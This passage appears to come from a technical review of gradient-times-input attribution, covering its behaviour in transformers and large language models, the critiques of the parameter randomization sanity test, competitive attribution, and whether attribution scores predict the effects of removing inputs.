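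The figures in Kokhlikyan and colleagues' paper are consistent with this. After each coloured sentence they print a number that is apparently its total score. For the trained model, this total is 4.3 with the multiplier and 0.0000002 without it. Without the multiplier, its absolute value also stays below one millionth at all fourteen randomization steps. Totals that small are typical of rounding errors, and scaling the scores to a standard length, as they did, would have made such errors large enough to colour the words. The text experiment is therefore probably weak evidence about removing the multiplier, though its result with the multiplier still holds.

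### Position vectors and residual connections

In a real transformer, the sum of products isn't always zero. BERT adds a position vector p to each word embedding, so that the model can tell the first word from the fifth, and a third vector that marks which of two text segments the word belongs to. LayerNorm then rescales the total. Leaving out the segment vector for simplicity, the products for e + p still add up to 0, but those for e alone need not:

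e·g = −p·g

If e is (2, 4) and p is (1, 0), their sum is (3, 4) as before, with gradients of −0.064 and 0.048. The word scores 0.064 and the position scores −0.064. A researcher who attributes the output to the combined vector, which might seem the more natural choice, gets 0, so the word's score is nonzero only because the position's score offsets it.

Residual connections also break the cancellation. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the embedding can bypass a normalization layer. In the function

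f = w·e/|e| + v·e

with v = (0.1, 0.1) and the same w and e = (3, 4), the output is 2.2 + 0.7 = 2.9. The products add up to 0.7, which is the contribution of the bypass alone.

Many newer language models, such as Llama, encode positions inside the attention mechanism instead of adding a position vector to the embedding. Their first attention layer receives only the normalized embedding, so rescaling the embedding doesn't change that layer's output. The scale matters once the residual connection adds this output to the original embedding, because a longer embedding makes up a larger share of the sum. Gradient-times-input measures the effect of changing that share, which is a strange way to define a word's contribution.

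### Treating the normalization as fixed

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out how much of the total score survives each kind of layer. For LayerNorm, the products at its input add up to the products at its output multiplied by

1 − Var / (ε + Var)

where Var is the variance of the numbers being normalized. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, use a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.000001 as typical values and put the loss at 99%. With those values, the formula actually gives a loss of 99.9999%.

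Attention breaks completeness in a different way. It computes a matching score for each pair of tokens, turns these scores into weights with a softmax, and averages information from the tokens using those weights. The input therefore affects the result through both the weights and the information being averaged. Ali and colleagues show that gradient-times-input adds an extra term to the total whenever the matching scores and the token vectors vary together, which they usually do.

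*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the overcounting with a numerical example. An input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give 12 and by 5 to give 15, and the matching score is 12·15 = 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the gradient is 120, so gradient-times-input gives 3·120 = 360. Doubling the input quadruples the output, so n is 2 and the attribution is twice as large as it should be.

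Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants during the backward pass, then applying ordinary gradient-times-input. In the example with w = (1, 2) and e = (3, 4), the length of 5 becomes a constant, so the gradients are 0.2 and 0.4. The products are 0.6 and 1.6, which add to the output of 2.2.

Freezing keeps the multiplier and changes only the gradient, which no longer describes how the real model responds to a small change. Halving the embedding would leave the real output at 2.2, but the frozen version predicts a fall to 1.1. Freezing is defensible for dividing up the output but misleading for predicting the effect of rescaling an embedding.

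Ali and colleagues tested their changes by adding tokens to a blank sentence in order of score and recording how quickly the correct class became probable. On SST-2, gradient-times-input scored 0.847, against 0.664 for a random order. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, and freezing only LayerNorm raised it to 0.907. Doing both gave 0.908, so nearly all the improvement came from freezing LayerNorm. On a transformer for digits, the unmodified gradient-times-input scores were supposed to divide up the output, but their totals were almost anticorrelated with it.

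Achtibat and colleagues also treat the normalization factor as a constant, but they let the scores pass back through the attention weights. Where two signals multiply, each receives half of the score. This prevents the double counting, but *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result can depend on the order of multiplication. For x₁·x₂·x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Halving gives scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies the first two numbers first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it starts with the last two. Gradient-times-input gives each input a score of 24 in either order. The output falls by exactly that amount when any one input is set to zero, though the three scores add up to 72.

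*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that the early code by Ali and colleagues left out part of layer-wise relevance propagation, as it had no special rule for the nonlinear steps between attention layers. The full method passes the whole score through such a step unchanged, which amounts to using h(z)/z instead of the slope.

### Results on larger language models

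Outside researchers run these comparisons on open models because computing gradients requires access to the weights. On LLaMa 2-7b, Achtibat and colleagues found that gradient-times-input was barely better than chance at ranking the tokens that mattered for predicting the next word of a Wikipedia text. It scored 0.18 ± 0.13, compared with −0.07 for random attributions. Integrated gradients scored 4.05, the method of Ali and colleagues 7.85, and AttnLRP 10.93.

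Gradient-times-input did better on questions whose answer appears in an accompanying text. With Mixtral 8x7b, the token it scored highest was part of the answer in 56% of cases, compared with 3% for random scores and 96% for AttnLRP. This test assumes that the model relies on the answer itself, an assumption that Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

Edin and colleagues compared the methods on seven models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. Their method, GIM, freezes the normalization factor, halves the gradient where signals multiply, and changes the backward pass through the softmax. The table gives the results for film reviews on three of the models. The scores measure how much the output degrades when the tokens with the highest attributions are removed, so higher is better.

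| Method | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| AttnLRP | not available | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| GIM | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Gradient-times-input did worst on all three, but its score varied widely between models. On tweets, it scored 0.73 with Qwen-2.5 3B, about the same as GIM's 0.72. All four methods keep an input multiplier, so its presence can't explain the large differences between them. GIM uses the embedding of a blank space as its baseline instead of zero, which may explain part of its advantage.

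On Llama-3.2 1B and a set of yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.69. Removing only the frozen normalization lowered the score to 0.36, removing only the halving lowered it to 0.45, and removing only the change to the softmax lowered it to 0.68. On Qwen-2.5 3B, however, the score for the same questions rose from 0.61 to 0.67 when the normalization was no longer frozen.

The change to the softmax addresses what Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of 0.5 and carry the same information. Lowering one token's matching score shifts weight to the other, so the result stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore 0, although lowering both together would change the output. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined. The problem resembles saturation. Multiplying by the input can't correct it, because the information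 is missing from the gradient.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) notes that if the log-probability of the next token changes nonlinearly as a word is masked, the error of a gradient-only estimate grows with the square of the change. Removing a whole word is a large change, so the error can be large.

No method is consistently the best. You and colleagues compared the methods' scores with the effect of masking one token at a time in BERT. On film-review sentences, the method of Ali and colleagues had a correlation of 0.52 with this effect, AttnLRP 0.22 and integrated gradients −0.05. On LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP ranked above the method of Ali and colleagues. The low figure for integrated gradients needs some caution, because You and colleagues rescaled every map so that its scores add up to 1, which reverses all the signs if the original total is negative.

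*ICE* (2026) compared gradient attributions with attention weights on seven models in six languages, and the better method again depended on the model and language. For LFM2 in French, the gradient scored 73.4% and attention 59.6%, while for Qwen in German attention was slightly ahead, at 82.7% to 80.4%. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that the tests can also favour one method, since some keep more of the text for methods with larger average scores.

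All these revisions keep the multiplier. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), which uses attributions to find causal links in time series, writes layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers as the input times a modified gradient. Work on language models has focused on repairing the gradient, and none of these comparisons tests the effect of leaving out the multiplier.

### Switching the multiplier off

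Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with and without the multiplier to find out how much structure it adds. In Captum, the option `multiply_by_inputs` turns the multiplier on or off for integrated gradients. The class for plain gradient-times-input has no such option, so a user has to request the gradient separately. The TruLens library has a similar option, `multiply_activation`, which is on by default. TruLens' *Attribution Methods* describes it as converting from "influence space" to "attribution space".

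Dropping the multiplier sacrifices completeness and makes the scores depend on the input's units. For text, each token is better scored by the Euclidean length of its resulting vector, since summing the vector's entries can give zero or rounding errors.

### Units inside the network

The same product can score units inside a network. Captum offers gradient-times-activation for any chosen layer, where the activation is the number a unit passes on. For integrated gradients at an inner layer, the multiplier in Captum is the layer's activations for the input minus its activations for the baseline. Researchers who look for the parts of a language model responsible for a behaviour often use a multiplier of this kind. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a name, and compute

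(activation on the first prompt − activation on the second prompt) × gradient on the first prompt

Attribution patching multiplies a unit's gradient by the difference in its activation between two prompts, to estimate how the output would change if the activation came from the second prompt. Edin and colleagues replaced the gradient with the modified one from GIM. On a benchmark that tests how well the selected connections reproduce the model's behaviour, the average score rose from 0.93 to 2.13, compared with 0.27 for a random selection. Unlike a pixel value, an activation depends on the weights of the layers below it, so randomizing those layers changes the multiplier as well as the gradient. But a unit with the same activation on both prompts still scores zero, however steep its gradient.

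## What the randomization test can and cannot show

Adebayo and colleagues designed the parameter randomization test to check whether a map depends on the model. Other researchers have since used it to rank attribution methods, assuming that a map that changes more is better. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that this ranking differed sharply from the results of a removal test, which replaces parts of the input and measures how the output changes.

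Both tests used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). The removal test replaced the 30 regions with the highest average scores in each map, one after another, with the same regions from a blurred copy of the photograph. The faster the predicted probability falls, the better the map identifies what the network relies on. Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better on this test than the gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients. In the randomization test, scored with SSIM, guided backpropagation did worse than those last three methods.

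The removal test may have its own bias. Blurring mainly changes fine detail, so a map that simply marks edges, as guided backpropagation does, could do well whether or not it depends on the network. The comparison did not include an edge detector, which would have shown how much of the advantage comes from this bias. Binder and colleagues concede that the blurred patches make the images partly implausible and that other replacements would give different results. But they point out that the removal test is at least run on a trained network, whereas randomization produces one that nobody would use.

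They trace the disagreement to two causes. The similarity measures reward noise, and a partly randomized network keeps some of what the original computed.

### Noise counts as sensitivity

For the same patch in two maps, A and B, SSIM is the product of two fractions:

SSIM = (2μ_A·μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is the mean of the scores in a patch, σ² is their variance, σ_AB is the covariance between the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Theorem 1 in the paper considers maps with given means and a covariance that is not negative. For these, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and it is then at most

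C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Suppose both patches have a variance of 1 and C₂ is 0.01. The second fraction is then about 0.50 for two patches with a covariance of 0.5, and 0.005 for unrelated patches. Independent random numbers have zero covariance, so a program that printed random numbers without using the network or the photograph would get the best score available. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation.

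Adding noise can also improve the test result of a method that isn't pure noise. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.6. Adding independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map itself, doubles both variances and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the correlation falls to 0.3. The method now seems much more sensitive to the weights, but the noise has only made it less precise.

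The gradients of deep ReLU networks vary so abruptly from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise, and so do gradient-times-input attributions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are less affected because they average many gradients. The gradient is the exact derivative and depends on the weights, but a quantity that changes erratically under almost any disturbance will also change under randomization.

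Replacing SSIM with the mean squared difference between the maps doesn't help. If each map has a mean square of 1, identical maps have a difference of 0, and unrelated maps with a mean of zero have a difference of 2. The gradient and integrated gradients both came close to 2. Binder and colleagues find this suspicious because noise would give the same result. But so would a faithful map if the randomized network relied on entirely different evidence, and the test can't distinguish between the two cases.

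The test's results can also vary with how researchers rescale the maps. Adebayo and colleagues divided by the largest absolute score, so a single extreme pixel can determine the scale of the whole map. Binder and colleagues divide by the square root of the mean squared score, which is more stable and keeps a score of zero at zero. The choice can change SSIM and the squared difference but not the rank correlation.

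### What the lower layers preserve

The cascade randomizes layers starting from the output, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test. The network is then g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower layers and g is the random upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output respond to it. A faithful map should give that pixel a score of zero before and after randomization.

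Binder and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16. They left the network unchanged up to layer 12, randomized everything above it five separate times, and computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Faces, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick stood out both before and after randomization. The surface of a lake and the grass were faint both times, as they were in maps that explained the activity at layer 12 itself.

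Theorem 2 concerns the pixels that φ does respond to. It considers two groups of activations that feed one unit, where every activation in the strong group is at least K times as large as any in the weak group. The unit's new weights come from a normal distribution centred on 0. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes at least as much is no more than

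1/2 − arctan(K/γ)/π

where γ is the square root of the number of weak activations divided by the number of strong ones.

| Gap K | Weak activations per strong one | Highest chance of a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 100 | 25% |

Strongly activated regions therefore usually still dominate the output of a random layer, unless the weak activations greatly outnumber the strong ones. Binder and colleagues also put activations measured in their three classifiers into the formula and found rather low probabilities that the weak activations would dominate.

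Gradient-times-input passes this advantage on to the scores. The score of an input to a unit is

(slope of the output with respect to the unit) × (weight × input)

as long as the unit is a ReLU that is on. The first factor is the same for all the unit's inputs, so the input with the larger product of weight and value gets the larger score. Shapley values and a common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation share this property for positive contributions. The plain gradient doesn't, because its score contains the weight but not the input.

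This is a reason to expect an input-scaled map to change less than a gradient map without being less faithful, since the contributions it shows have changed less. The same reasoning applies at the end of the cascade, when every layer is random. The pixel values are then the only unchanged activations, so Theorem 2 applies to bright and dim pixels. For a pixel a tenth as bright as another, it gives 3%. This is half the 6% calculated earlier for absolute scores, because the 6% also includes cases where the dim pixel's score is large and has the opposite sign.

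On this view, the resemblance that critics attribute to the multiplier correctly reflects how much each pixel contributes. Bright pixels do tend to contribute more to a random network's output than dim ones. But they would do so whatever the original network had learned, so the argument supports gradient-times-input as an account of contributions, not as evidence about training.

The theorem also covers only a single unit. For whole networks, the evidence that maps keep their structure in this way is mostly example images.

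### Connections that bypass the random layer

In many image classifiers, such as ResNets, residual connections let the signal bypass a layer with random weights. Suppose the bypass contributes 4x₁ + x₂ to the class score, and the layer contributes 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ when trained and −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ when randomized.

| | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Trained layer | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Random layer | 3.7 | 1.6 |
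| Bypass alone | 4 | 1 |

The layer's own contribution has changed sign for both inputs, but x₁ still matters most, so a map that did not rank x₁ first would be wrong.

Binder and colleagues found this pattern in ResNet-34. After they randomized one convolutional layer near the output, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores, and the map made with layer-wise relevance propagation barely changed. When they separated the two routes, they found that the contribution through the random layer had changed a great deal, but it was smaller than the contribution through the bypass, which was practically the same as before.

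This objection is strongest when researchers randomize a single layer. The cascade randomizes the output layer first, so the class scores lose their meaning even if the bypass preserves the features below.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They conclude that similarity scores can show whether randomization affects a map, but can't be used to rank two methods whose maps are both affected. They suggest comparing only the pixels that the model responds to, and leaving out what passes through the bypass. Both refinements are hard to define precisely, and the second depends on the network's design. They also expect randomizing from the bottom up to behave differently, because it removes the strong activations at the start.

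### Tasks on which a random network gives the right map

A handwritten digit is usually the only object in its image. If a random network preserves the digit's shape, its map may highlight the digit, as a correct map of the trained network should. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the similarity of the two maps is then no evidence for or against the attribution method. They suspect the same is true of ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone and near the centre.

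They set this out as a causal graph with four variables: the task T, the image X, the choice of model M (trained or random) and the map S. The arrows are

T → X, T → M, X → S, M → S

The task determines which images researchers use and what the trained model learns, and the image and the model together determine the map. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the task confounds the comparison, because it links the model to the map by a second route, through the images. Their corrected effect for an image x is an average over tasks:

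Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

where Mₜ is the model trained on task t and M′ is the random model.

The test compares the trained and randomized models on the same image, so the input X can't confound the comparison, and "confounding" is not quite the right word here. The trained model still varies with the task. A method's maps may change little on one task and a lot on another, which is enough for the practical argument.

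To show the effect, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks on which a trained network should use different parts of the image than a random network does. In the simplest task, they deleted the bottom half of each MNIST digit with 50% probability and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. On a whole digit, this network's guided backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. The two maps had been nearly the same when the trained network's task was to name the digit.

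They also added a random rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the shape and another to classify the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy on test images. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

The test with photographs used pairs of small pictures placed side by side. One picture came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class of the picture from the first group. A ResNet18 trained on this task reached about 77% accuracy, and its attribution maps for an espresso beside a baboon marked only the espresso. The maps for a random ResNet18 and for one with ordinary ImageNet training marked both.

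Yona and Greenfeld tested only the gradient and guided backpropagation. Both methods passed on all these tasks, so they see no reason in the randomization test to prefer one over the other. They show example maps as evidence but give no similarity scores. Gradient-times-input would probably also pass on the paired photographs, since a gradient close to zero over the baboon makes the product close to zero there too.

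A single task on which the maps differ refutes the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, but it doesn't make the method useful on tasks where the maps look the same, such as the one with the X-ray of a hand. The experiments show that the original verdict applies to a method on a particular task rather than to the method in general.

### Competition between labels

Gupta and Arora accept the randomization test and change the attribution method so that it passes. Their method, competitive gradient-times-input, first computes the usual scores for every label in the classification task. It then keeps the chosen label's score at a pixel in only two cases:

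- The score is positive and higher than every other label's score there.
- The score is negative and lower than every other label's score there.

All other scores become zero. The idea is that a pixel that supports "7" more strongly than "3" shouldn't count as evidence for "3".

The pixel's value has no effect on which label wins, as an example with three labels shows.

| Label | Gradient | Score at a brightness of 0.1 | Score at a brightness of 1 | Kept? |
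|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | yes, highest |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | no |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.04 | −0.4 | yes, lowest |

At a given pixel, every label's gradient is multiplied by the same input value, so a positive value leaves the order of the labels unchanged. A negative value reverses the order, but the highest and lowest labels only swap places, and both still keep their scores. Which labels keep their scores therefore depends only on the gradients, and the input value affects only the size of those scores.

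In a randomized network, no label has a systematic advantage. With k labels, Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel keeps its score with a probability of 1/k. Their rule seems to allow about twice as many survivors, because a label can win from either end. If the gradients for different labels are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability is

(2/k)·(1 − 1/2ᵏ)

The term in brackets excludes cases where the highest score is negative or the lowest is positive. With ten labels, about 20% of the nonzero scores remain instead of 10%. With 1,000 labels, 0.2% remain instead of 0.1%. The map is almost blank in both of these last cases, since even 0.2% is only about 25 of the 12,288 values in a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels.

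Gupta and Arora's experimental results, which they judged by eye, are consistent with this. On VGG-19, the competitive maps of a bird became almost blank once the output layer was randomized, while ordinary gradient-times-input still showed the bird after several blocks had been randomized. Competition also removed much, but not all, of the bird from maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. The label randomization test used a network trained to more than 98% accuracy on shuffled MNIST labels. A handwritten 3 was still visible in the ordinary map but not in the competitive one.

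It is harder to explain why the competition doesn't also erase a trained network's map. Gupta and Arora start from completeness, the property that the products for a label add up to its class score. An accurate network often gives the chosen label two or four times the score of the others, so the chosen label's gradient aligns more closely with the input. When they simulated one rival label whose gradient partly overlapped with the chosen label's, a substantial share of the chosen label's total survived.

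On ImageNet, however, each label competes with 999 others. Gupta and Arora add that each label concentrates its scores on few pixels. If every label has high scores at a fifth of the pixels, two labels compete at only 4% of them. But about 200 of the 999 other labels would then have high scores at any given pixel, so the two-label estimate doesn't apply. The example maps for the trained VGG-19 look about as good as the ordinary ones, but the theory doesn't explain why.

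Passing the test by going blank is also weak evidence that the remaining scores are right. An edge detector that shows its edge map only when the classifier is more than 50% confident would pass too, because the map would vanish once the output layer was random. But it would never show which edges the classifier had used. Competitive gradient-times-input is better justified because the gradients determine which pixels remain, but the test can't measure that difference.

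### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes two modified tests, the Smooth test and the Efficient test, that address the problems with noise and with the order of the layers. The Smooth test adds random noise to the input several times, averages the resulting maps, and then compares the trained network with the randomized one. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up. Hedström and colleagues recommend 50 noisy copies because the results change little beyond that.

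On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the averaging strongly increased the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad, and barely changed that of guided backpropagation. Some of the gradient methods' apparent sensitivity was therefore noise, as expected from Theorem 1. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Roughly nine-tenths of it remained, so the noise that averaging removes can't be the main reason the methods differ.

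The averaging also turns the gradient into SmoothGrad, so the test no longer assesses the plain gradient that a user would see. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that removing a method's noise before evaluating it may give unrepresentative results.

The Efficient test dispenses with similarity. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram:

H = −(p₁·log p₁ + p₂·log p₂ + …)

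where each p is the share of pixels in one bin. Entropy is low when most pixels fall into a few bins and high when they spread evenly. The result of the test is the relative increase after the whole network has become random:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

A map that depends on the model should become less orderly, which gives a positive value. The test needs only two maps per image, and the order of the layers doesn't matter.

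However, a histogram doesn't record where the scores are. Moving every score to a different pixel would leave the entropy unchanged. The original complaint about gradient-times-input was that the outline of the bird survives, and the test can't detect whether it does. The input also limits how far the entropy can rise. If 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black and score 0, they all fall into one bin. With 100 bins and natural logarithms, the highest possible entropy is then 1.42, compared with 4.61 for evenly spread scores.

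Hedström and colleagues compared ten attribution methods, including gradient-times-input, on two ImageNet classifiers and two small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The original and Efficient tests produced considerably different rankings, and guided backpropagation moved above the gradient methods in the Efficient test. The comparison also included random scores, which should come last. The Efficient test ranked them lower than the original did, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or ε-LRP still did slightly worse than them.

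They then scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1 for 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods. A test scores well if its results stay similar when the input or weights are disturbed slightly and change when they are disturbed severely. The Efficient test scored highest in nine combinations, the Smooth test in seven and the original in none.

The table shows the results for the group that contains gradient-times-input, along with the absolute gradient map and a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation.

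| Dataset and network | Original test | Smooth test | Efficient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.653 | 0.610 | 0.717 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.740 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.691 | 0.658 | 0.709 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.651 |

For this group, the Smooth test did slightly worse than the original every time. The Efficient test's advantage is clear on the digits but negligible on VGG-16. A test can be reliable in this sense without measuring the right thing.

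When Hedström and colleagues randomized the network, the attributions from all ten methods changed to some degree. They conclude that all ten pass the test as a yes-or-no check, including guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues had judged to fail. Used this way, the test is of little help in choosing among the ten methods.

### Two applications from 2026

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, the measures give conflicting results for a method closely related to gradient-times-input. The paper rewrites a ReLU network as the difference between two networks with no negative weights. One of its methods, SplitLRP, applies ε-LRP to this pair, which the paper describes as effectively a scaled version of gradient-times-input. For the randomization test, the researchers replaced the weights of the last three layers of VGG-16 with random numbers and compared the attribution maps for 566 photographs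 before and after.

| Method | HOG | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| SplitLRP at layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |

With the new weights, SplitLRP ordered the pixels almost exactly as before, so by rank correlation it was insensitive to the change. But its SSIM was lower than that of gradient-times-input, so by SSIM it would be the more sensitive of the two. The gradient's rank correlation of 0.416 is also misleading, because the researchers used Captum's default settings, which keep only the gradient's magnitude and leave no signs that could differ.

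The paper attributes the insensitivity to the enormous gradients that accumulate when no weight is negative. Such weights can also make the lower layers receive nearly the same pattern whatever the top layers send. Suppose, for example, that each layer turns a backward signal (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b). After three layers, the signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (14, 13) and (13, 14). Randomizing the top layers doesn't prevent this convergence, since splitting the network makes the new weights non-negative too.

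Ordinary gradient-times-input also multiplies by the input, but its signed correlation on the same network was close to zero, so the multiplier can't be the main cause here.

*Hidden Monotonicity* claims that its two other methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, changed substantially more than all the established methods. This is true for SSIM, where they scored between 0.09 and 0.32, but not for rank correlation, where they scored between 0.096 and 0.729 and gradient-times-input changed more, scoring 0.082.

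Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, use the test in the more limited way that Binder and colleagues recommend. Their software draws attribution maps for the weather model Aurora, showing, for example, which temperatures and humidities around the world influenced a humidity forecast for Zurich. When they randomized the whole model, the learned structure disappeared from the maps. The integrated gradients scores also added up to the correct total within about 1% in most cases. Koprolin and colleagues treat both results as necessary checks, not a full diagnosis. In the Zurich example, integrated gradients marked warm air southeast of the city. To check whether this was an artifact of the baseline, they used RISE, which masks random parts of the input and records how the forecast changes. RISE highlighted similar regions.

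## Whether the scores predict the effect of changing the input

Like RISE, many evaluations change the input but not the model. Researchers use the scores to predict how a change will affect the output, then make the change and compare the result with the prediction. Whether the multiplier helps depends largely on the kind of change.

### Large changes and small ones

Ancona and colleagues have an exact identity for the removal of a single input:

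S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ · (average gradient for xᵢ between 0 and its actual value)

where the other inputs stay fixed. They call the left side Occlusion-1 and treat it as an attribution method in its own right. Because the right side contains the input value, a removal test has an input multiplier built in and favours scores that have one too. If a test instead raises each input by the same tiny amount δ, the output changes by about δ·gᵢ, which favours the gradient.

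A small nonlinear function shows both effects:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₂

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the output is 8.

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| Rise in output when the input grows by 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gradient-times-input | 4 | 8 |
| Fall in output when the input goes to 0 | 4 | 8 |

The gradient ranks the inputs correctly by the effect of the small change but not by the effect of removal, and the product does the opposite. The product predicts the effect of both removals exactly, because the gradient for each input stays constant while only that input changes. The prediction isn't exact in general. For x₁², the product is twice the actual fall in the output.

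A linear model gives an idea of how much a removal test can favour the product. Suppose the weights average zero and are unrelated to the image. If a researcher sums the gradients of randomly chosen pixels and compares the sums with the effect of setting those pixels to 0, the correlation is about

mean pixel value / root mean square pixel value

For a digit with 20% white pixels (1) and 80% black pixels (0), the gradient's correlation with the effect of setting each pixel to 0 is 0.45. If black is −1 instead, the correlation is −0.6, because setting a black pixel to 0 now makes it brighter. Gradient-times-input has a correlation of 1 in both encodings.

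The result reverses if the researcher adds independent noise of equal strength to every pixel. The gradient then predicts the change in output perfectly, while using the product in its place gives a correlation of 0.45 or −0.6. The gradients are exact in both tests, so a score can do poorly in one simply because it predicts the effect of the other kind of change. This is why Kokhlikyan and colleagues used a different kind of change for each version of the score when they measured infidelity.

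### Removing several inputs at once

Changing several inputs together can have an effect that changing any one of them alone does not. Ancona and colleagues found signs of this in their handwritten 0, whose empty centre scored highly under integrated gradients but not under Occlusion-1. They set pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest scores in each map. The order from Occlusion-1 changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Filling in a single pixel of the empty space may matter little, but filling in many makes the 0 harder to recognize.

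"Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks" defines a property, Sensitivity-n, to test whether scores predict the effect of changing the input. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n inputs, the scores add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero. When n is the total number of inputs, this is completeness. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition.

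For the function x₁x₂ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, no set of scores can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n. Removing x₁ alone lowers the output by 4, and removing x₂ alone lowers it by 8, so Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 4 and 8. Those add up to 12, but removing both inputs lowers the output from 8 to 0, so Sensitivity-2 requires a total of 8. Gradient-times-input gives 4 and 8, which satisfies only Sensitivity-1. Integrated gradients gives 2 and 6, which satisfies only Sensitivity-2.

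Ancona and colleagues present a proof that the methods in their comparison are exact for every group size only if the model is linear. They argue that a nonlinear model must contain two inputs whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals, which is not quite true. S = x₁² + 3x₂ is nonlinear, but removing x₁ has the same effect whether or not x₂ is there, so Occlusion-1 and integrated gradients are exact for every group, and only gradient-times-input is inexact. The other two methods become inexact when inputs interact, as they normally do in deep networks.

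Since exactness is out of reach, they measured how close each method comes. For each group size, from one input to about 80% of them, they drew 100 random groups from a sample. They then computed the correlation between each group's summed scores and the change in output when they set the group to zero, and averaged the result over 1,000 samples per dataset. The tests covered these models:

- An MLP and a CNN for MNIST, each with four different nonlinear functions.
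- A CNN for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
- Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs.
- An MLP and an LSTM for film reviews from the IMDB website.

Occlusion-1 was best at finding the few most important inputs, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups of inputs grew. For effects that involve many inputs together, Ancona and colleagues recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation. In some networks, including the MNIST MLP with tanh, gradient-times-input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods did. Ancona and colleagues take this to mean that the gradient at the input is close to the average gradient between the input and zero. On the film-review MLP, all the methods gave the same result, with the highest possible correlation at almost every group size. That network is very shallow and behaves almost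 like a linear model, in which each word contributes independently of its context.

All the gradient-based methods did much worse on Inception v3, where they were poor at predicting whether removing a pixel would raise or lower the output. This limits the defence of input-scaled maps that relies on their signs. The signs changed with the weights in the randomization tests, but they can still incorrectly predict the effect of removing a pixel. For simpler networks, the correlation was close to 1 for at least some group sizes, so negative scores there can correctly identify evidence against a class.

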